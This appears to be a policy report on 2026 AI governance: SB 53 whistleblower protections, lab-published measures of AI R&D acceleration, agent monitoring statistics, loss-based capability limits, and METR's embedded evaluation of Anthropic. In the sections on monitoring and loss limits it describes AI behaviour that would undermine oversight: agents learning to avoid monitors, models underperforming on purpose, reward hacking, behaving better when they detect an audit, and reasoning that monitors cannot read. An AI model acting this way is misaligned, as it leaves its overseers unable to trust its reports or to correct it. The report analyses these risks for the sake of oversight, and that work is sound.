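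SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer can't punish them for giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a similar colleague with the power to investigate, and it can't use a contract to stop them from doing so. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

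Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and generally pass the reports to directors every quarter. In court, an employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Reports from these employees are exempt from the public records law, and under CounselStack's text of the law, the attorney general may share them with the federal government and other agencies.

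SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. A product engineer who happens to find strange transcripts may not count as a covered employee, and neither may someone at an outside testing company such as Irregular. The law also doesn't cover talking to a journalist, so if Reuters' sources were OpenAI employees, it would probably not have protected them. It might not have protected them for telling the attorney general either, because it's hard to describe a wiki full of messages as a catastrophic risk.

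California's general whistleblower law covers many more employees, but it mainly protects those who report suspected legal violations. If a company had no duty to report an incident, failing to report it may not be a violation. The narrow definition of an incident therefore also weakens the whistleblower rules. Lowering the reporting threshold would let staff safely disclose more.

European law protects more people. The EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act, and the directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, such as when the authorities fail to act. The person still has to be reporting a breach, and it isn't clear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco.

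Employees may not use their whistleblower rights, even if those rights are strong. A safety team may be so small that managers can guess who complained, especially if the company logs who opened which transcript. Employees may also have much of their wealth in the company's shares. In 2024, after public criticism, OpenAI released former staff from agreements that had barred them from disparaging it.

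An investigator can make it safer for employees to speak up by interviewing everyone who worked on an incident, so that no one stands out for talking. Anthropic's agreement with METR makes this possible by letting staff share confidential information. But none of this would have revealed the January break-in sooner, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it until August.

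## Measurements that companies propose for tracking AI progress

Incident reports cover particular failures. In the autumn of 2026, companies also began publishing measurements of their everyday work to show how quickly AI is improving and how much of the improvement comes from AI itself. Governments care about the pace because it affects whether their other arrangements are adequate. A 30-day test or a quarterly summary may be enough if a company produces a better model once a year, but not if it produces one every two months.

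Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: the share of AI research that AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic published it days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic explained its methods so that other companies could copy them, as Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

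### The share of research that AI does

Anthropic grades its research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale resembles the one for self-driving cars. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 4, AI "leads", which means a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while AI does most of the work. At level 5, AI works alone.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work AI did.

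Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with staff on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely alone.

The obvious weakness is that Claude graded itself. Anthropic could deal with this fairly easily by letting outsiders choose a few hundred tasks at random and grade them again. Deciding how much each task should count would be harder. Tidying a chart and choosing next year's research direction are both tasks, but a company could automate thousands of tasks like the first without giving up control of anything important.

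The share also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now take none. The remaining work would take 74% of the original time, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Yet Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an outside analysis reported by AP (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the analysts found most informative. Both figures may be right, because Claude also speeds up tasks it only helps with, and a company can move faster by adding staff and chips.

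When AI speeds up researchers' work, they also do more of other kinds of work, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Redwood Research's blog. A researcher who once ran three versions of an experiment may now have Claude run fifty. Claude then does a larger share of the tasks but has replaced very little human work.

Google DeepMind measured its progress differently and found no significant speed-up, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

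In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) covers the interview.

These statements may be compatible. If improvements get harder to find over time, AI could be contributing a great deal even if the index keeps rising at its old rate. The interview also came later, so things may have changed. But officials would probably have concluded that there was no hurry if they had read only the October report, and that the matter was urgent if they had read only the interview. They couldn't find out which impression was closer to the truth, because Google holds the index, the benchmarks behind it and the records of who wrote the code.

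Officials can't use these figures to compare the two companies either, because if two labs had identical working habits, one could report 88% and the other 26%. Google's 88% counts code changes that needed a person, including changes that the person only steered. Anthropic's 26% counts tasks that Claude led, although a person gives the instructions for those too.

### Oversight of agents

About 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time inside Anthropic in August, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a Chinese financial news report. A live monitor checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000 in total.

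Another system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look. Software selects the 50 or so with the highest priority for people to review, which is about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

As Yang warns, the blocked share is not a rate of errors or dangerous behaviour. If the monitor catches every harmful action and blocks nothing else, about one decision in 47,000 is harmful. If it catches only a fifth of them, the agents attempted around 100,000 harmful actions in August and carried out about 80,000. Anthropic would have published 0.002% in both cases. The figure could also fall because the agents improved, because they learned to avoid the monitor, or because somebody made the monitor less sensitive.

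Officials would need to know what share of harmful actions the monitor catches. Anthropic could estimate this by having testers insert realistic harmful actions into the agents' work and counting how many the monitor caught. The testers would have to include difficult cases, like the incident that Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors missed.

### Where the computing power goes

For its third measure, Anthropic tracked how it used its computing power from 13 to 20 July. Safety research received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for research driven by AI. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so these shares are a poor guide to how much effort the company puts into safety.

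One week is also a short sample. A single large training run could change the result substantially, and a company could pick a week that made it look good. Percentages also leave out the totals. If a company doubled its computing power and kept safety at 6%, the percentage would not show that the computing power used for safety research and for everything else had doubled.

Even so, outsiders have a better chance of checking computing power than the other two measures, because chips are physical objects that companies buy, house and power. Anthropic, quoted by Wheatley, describes computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

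*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an AI company's use of computing power might be checked. The company would log every job on its chips, recording who or what started it, how long it ran, which type of chip it ran on, and which model, code or data it used. It would convert the different chips into a common unit, decide whether each job served to improve AI capabilities, and estimate how much capacity was idle. About every two weeks it would publish the totals with an estimate of the error. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

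The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random but with bigger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the computing power in that category actually went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would drop to 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities work.

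Dean and Larsen think a determined company could evade their basic scheme by renting chips elsewhere and leaving them out of the log, or by labeling capabilities work as something else. They expect additional measures to keep the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points, the error would be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic published.

Work can be hard to label as safety or capabilities even when everyone is honest. Stopping agents from deleting files, for example, makes them both safer and more useful for research. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward counting work as capabilities, because companies may reframe their work to escape a limit. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an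 AI company does as capabilities, but this would remove the reason to spend more on safety. Under a strict definition, Anthropic's 6% might be smaller.

Outside researchers can help check a company's reported total computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. An auditor could compare an estimate like this with a company's own log and ask about any missing chips. But the range is wide enough that a company with 15% could declare 10%, leaving out a third of its chips, without contradicting the estimate.

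Estimates of individual sites are useful where companies disclose little. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November report on Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch estimated that the site had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. That capacity limits what anyone could train there, but the estimate doesn't show who is using the machines, or whether they are running a safety experiment, serving customers or training the next model.

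### What loss and perplexity measure

On 22 November, OpenAI proposed a different measurement: how well models predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their results and use them to set shared safety standards. OpenAI published its own figures even though they would help competitors.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the loss, developers take text that the model has not seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually followed, and average the negative natural logarithms:

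*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(next token, given the text so far)

Here *N* is the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, *e*ᴸ.

Suppose a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average to a loss of 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.15, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A perfect model would give every correct token a probability of 1, resulting in a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible values.

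OpenAI's figures are all below 1, so they can't be perplexities. Raschka confirms in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that the company's chart shows log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. The table converts figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the debate by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The table's last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

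| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The distinction has practical consequences. If officials wrote an agreement that forbade models with "a perplexity below 0.7", no model could ever break it.

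The numbers look close together, but Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that benchmarks stop measuring progress once models answer nearly everything correctly, whereas loss has continued to track it. Developers can also measure loss early, before the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant. A government that received the figure then would learn of a powerful model months before its release.

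### The bend in the curve

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models, all measured on the same private sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to these figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR estimates the speed-up at roughly 4 to 10 times. Scores on a broad index of capabilities have not accelerated as much.

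At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, by February 2027. At the old rate, it would take until the spring of 2028. The new rate is based on less than a year of models, so officials would be unwise to plan around either date, but they could reasonably ask OpenAI for each new figure as soon as the company has it.

Some of the bend might come from how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that the chart may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If a new method produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even though the model is no worse at predicting the text as a whole. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it might explain why the curve looked flat beforehand, but it can't easily explain a steep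 fall in 2026. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

The sample is also all code. Raschka mentions that some gains in pre-training may come from working out how much code to include in the training data. A developer that included more code would probably get a lower loss on this test, but the model might be no better at biology.

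Anthropic's figures are some evidence that the bend is real. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves, because the companies use different data and units. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. It fell about twice as fast after April as before, which is a much gentler bend than OpenAI's.

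Governments also learned that Anthropic had three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, which neither company had been obliged to disclose. The August model already had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, and the November model was well ahead of it. Only days earlier, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its figures, so one company's disclosure may have put useful pressure on the other.

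### Which models a loss limit would catch

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

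Kaplan supports shared measures, but objects that loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training. He compares loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index because Anthropic had improved them through later training.

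The table illustrates the problem by applying two hypothetical limits to OpenAI's models, a minimum loss of 0.88 and a maximum capability score of 140.

| Model | Loss | Capability score | Caught by the loss limit? | Caught by the capability limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |
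| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | Yes | Yes |

The loss limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Changing the limit wouldn't help, because any limit strict enough to block o3 would also block GPT-4.5. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model is likely to be able to do, but not the most. Measured by loss, OpenAI's models hardly improved for almost three years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although reasoning models arrived in between.

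One weakness of Kaplan's capability scores is that Anthropic calculates them. The reference page *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. That could distort comparisons between the companies' models, such as Fable 5.2 (179.4) and GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4). It matters less when comparing o3 with GPT-4.5, because both are OpenAI models and their scores are far apart.

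### What companies would do under a limit

A measure may stop working well once it becomes a limit, because developers then have a reason to distort it. Kaplan argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Near the end of pre-training, for example, they normally reduce the size of each adjustment to the weights, which improves the model's predictions. A developer could do this differently, report a higher loss, and recover the difference in later training. It could also add other training goals, use a method that doesn't predict the next token, or leave the test text in a format that the model hasn't learned.

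None of this has to be deliberate cheating. Customers never see the loss, so a company gives up almost nothing when the loss gets worse. A developer that wanted a lower score on the capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. But the index can still understate capability, because a model can underperform on purpose and the company chooses how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance.

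Kaplan worries more that a loss limit would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks in training environments and receives rewards for good results. Companies could start from a smaller, cheaper base model and do much more reinforcement learning afterwards, or quietly move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, the model may learn to seek high scores rather than do what people wanted, and more training strengthens that behaviour. Anthropic links some of its recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

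Kaplan cites an automated audit of four models that went through later training together as evidence that stronger base models are safer. On the audit's score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. The pattern is consistent, but it covers four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at noticing tests, and in peralice's small experiment it cheated much less often when the prompt mentioned a test. Its low score may therefore reflect how well it recognises an audit.

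Anthropic and OpenAI each have a commercial interest in their own argument, because each would prefer a limit that restricts its rival's methods more than its own. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they give a government good reason to get the underlying data before choosing between them.

### Whether anyone can monitor the model

OpenAI's proposed first gate would require a developer to show, before moving past the limit, that it could still monitor what its models were doing. Much of that monitoring currently relies on the reasoning that models write out before they act. A monitor can detect a plan to cheat in this reasoning before the model carries it out.

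Loss is a sensible trigger for this check. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out any reasoning. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. A limit based on capability scores might miss this change, since two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much of their thinking anyone can read.

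Kaplan agrees that the danger is real but replies that the models used as monitors improve along with the models they monitor. A better monitor may detect a suspicious action that a weaker one would miss, but it still can't read reasoning that the other model never wrote down.

Somebody would also have to decide when a developer had passed the gate. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt and apply the limits itself. The company that wanted to train the next model would then measure the loss, test its own monitors and judge whether the results were good enough. Anthropic's safety framework already works in much this way, and the company has rewritten the framework's thresholds more than once.

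### Measuring several things at once

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Each would cover something that loss doesn't measure. For example, if a company started using more reinforcement learning, its loss would change little, but its capability score would rise.

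The same post gives governments a reason to rely less on the amount of computing power used in a training run. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's SB 53 applies. If Anthropic's figures include the later fine-tuning that the law counts, some of the most capable models in the world fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever crossing the threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ instead, and acknowledges that transparency alone is no longer enough.

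Nobody outside a company can currently reproduce its loss figures. Customers can use only the finished model, but the loss is measured on the base model it was built from. OpenAI also reasonably keeps its test text private, since a model could otherwise train on it. An evaluator could avoid both problems by bringing a secret collection of text to the company and running the base model on the company's machines. The evaluator would have to use the same collection at every company and count the loss per character rather than per token, so that different ways of dividing the text didn't affect the result. A fingerprint of the base model's weights would help to prevent the company from substituting a weaker model, provided that the company's training records showed which released model was built from that base model.

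## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company for weeks or months, with access to systems, data and staff that outsiders normally don't have. The evaluator can check some of the measurements the company publishes about itself by asking staff how they arrived at a number, requesting the data behind it and calculating a number independently. So far, though, companies grant this access voluntarily and have a large say in how much of the evidence becomes public.

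METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the most detailed example. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI itself. It published the results on 5 November, with a review of the claims in Anthropic's August risk report on the same subject.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, or roughly six months of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

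Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its internal models, forecasts for a future model, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the METR team also saw staffing data and employee surveys.

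One of the more useful items was a list of dates. Unreleased models have no release date, so METR used the day most Anthropic employees got access to each one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this let the team put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself and wasn't given the chance, so it had to rely on the scores Anthropic had recorded. If Anthropic had set up a test badly, or had put more effort into getting good results from its newer models, METR might have noticed from the records and interviews, but it couldn't rerun the test to check.

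### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

In its main analysis, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of which models to include and its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which an official would read as almost no change, to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

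The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Separately, Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

The unreleased models make the acceleration hard to dismiss. Mowshowitz points out that they don't fit the explanation that there was a single jump when Anthropic announced Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged, which someone could argue from the public models alone. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. No outsider could have done this calculation in October, because neither the models nor their scores were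 public.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The conclusion covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. It's unclear how much faster models are improving at open-ended work, such as deciding which research question is worth a month of computing time. Even on the graded tasks, the benchmarks are getting less informative as models approach full marks.

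### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI supplied about 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. This arithmetic is crude because the causes probably reinforce each other, since extra staff achieve more when they have better tools.

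METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. It had much more trouble separating AI's effect from the effects of other factors. Those other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

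Informal polls on the company's Slack produced a much higher estimate. Employees who voted in October said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave these votes little weight. A researcher who writes an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for chips to run it, and many experiments lead nowhere, no matter how quickly they are written.

Nobody can run the same company for a year without AI and compare the results, so any figure for AI's share is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic could get firmer evidence by picking some tasks at random and asking staff to do them without AI. But this would slow its work somewhat, and a sample of small tasks wouldn't show AI's effect on a whole research programme.

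According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year. The second finding may be the most important in the assessment for a government deciding how quickly to act, but it's one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

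### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic published its August risk report on the 14th, covering the period up to 15 July, as The Next Web noted. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. But in a passage that Brinsa quotes, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

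Brinsa reports that METR also did its own calculation from figures in the private version and found a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as roughly two rather than less than two.

Anthropic had grounds for the public sentence, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the sentence would have been equally true if the figure had been 1.2. In late September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5, which is also compatible with almost any higher figure. An outside expert could not have learned from either sentence that the company's own estimate was close to 2. METR could see the problem because it had both versions, and this is probably the strongest evidence so far that embedded access is worth having.

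The August figure and METR's October estimate measure slightly different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the research would go without AI. METR's estimate of "twice as fast" compares Anthropic with its own past, when staff already had some help from AI, and includes the effect of hiring and other changes. So the two numbers don't show that the pace stayed the same between July and October.

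The factor of 2 matters because of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

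Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. After reading the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic rated the risk "low" in its August report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident than before, partly because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. Anthropic's executives still make the decision. METR can disagree publicly, but its opinion doesn't trigger any action.

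An evaluator can also agree with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. METR did this in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to argue that the risk was very low. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Officials who learned only that METR had "agreed with" the report would not have known about these flaws in Anthropic's argument.

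### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment without METR's consent. It redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers whether a finding depended on the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better Anthropic's methods are getting, apart from any increase in computing power), and forecasts.

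METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions matter more, because another team with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions would make the work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them on the same grounds, saying the details were commercially sensitive.

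This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have. A detailed account of what makes AI research go faster would help anybody who wanted to speed up, and Anthropic's chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. The reason is also convenient, because the same information is worth a great deal of money. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell its shares to the public at the time. Readers can't tell how many of the redactions Anthropic would have made if it had cared only about safety. The argument is also much weaker as a reason to withhold the evidence from a government agency that doesn't build models and can keep a secret.

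Anthropic also dropped part of the assessment midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which is one of the three measures that Anthropic publishes about itself. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping the check, such as a lack of staff time. But a company that can drop questions midway can drop one whose answer looks bad, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened. The loss matters because computing power is the measure that outsiders have the best chance of verifying.

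### How independent METR is

METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR handled this reasonably well, but the problem will keep coming up because frontier developers most want to hire the people best able to assess them, and can pay far more than a nonprofit can.

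METR is funded by donations rather than by the companies, and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to METR's *Updates*. But it depends on the companies for access, and it admitted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether they let it in again. That influence would be harder to detect than a fee, which would be visible in a contract, because outsiders can't see when an evaluator has softened a sentence to get invited back.

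Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also argues that METR isn't independent by the standards of other professions. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

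Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment. The assessment gives some evidence on both sides. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it was willing to criticise Anthropic. It revealed that the private risk report was less reassuring than the public one, and it said that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold that the company hadn't acknowledged crossing. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed.

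However, the main finding suited Anthropic. Its chief executive had spent the autumn arguing that AI was speeding up AI research, and METR's estimate supported him. A harder test would be a finding that the company badly wanted to keep quiet. The computing check also supports Gyges on authority, because METR could report that Anthropic had dropped the check but couldn't insist on doing it.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different worry, which more staff and stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not remove. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that an evaluator could cleanly verify or falsify. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned to do well on that benchmark.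 Experts will therefore disagree about what the evidence means. Cotra concludes that the evidence should be public, so that people can argue about it and work out proper standards over time. If that's right, an assessment that lacks most of the best evidence can reassure or alarm people today, but it helps much less with building standards.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, while METR was already working inside Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded outsiders. They would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any agreement to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately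 committed to doing this, regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same.

The comparison with banks makes the proposal look better than it is. A bank supervisor works for the state, so the bank can't end the visit or choose a different supervisor. Under the pledge, the evaluators would be there because the company invited them.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that the arrangement had started, with six METR staff receiving company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access as close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal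 AI Tools*, 2026). The November assessment suggests that these two rules may let Anthropic remove most of the reasons for METR's conclusion, though METR can always publish the conclusion itself.

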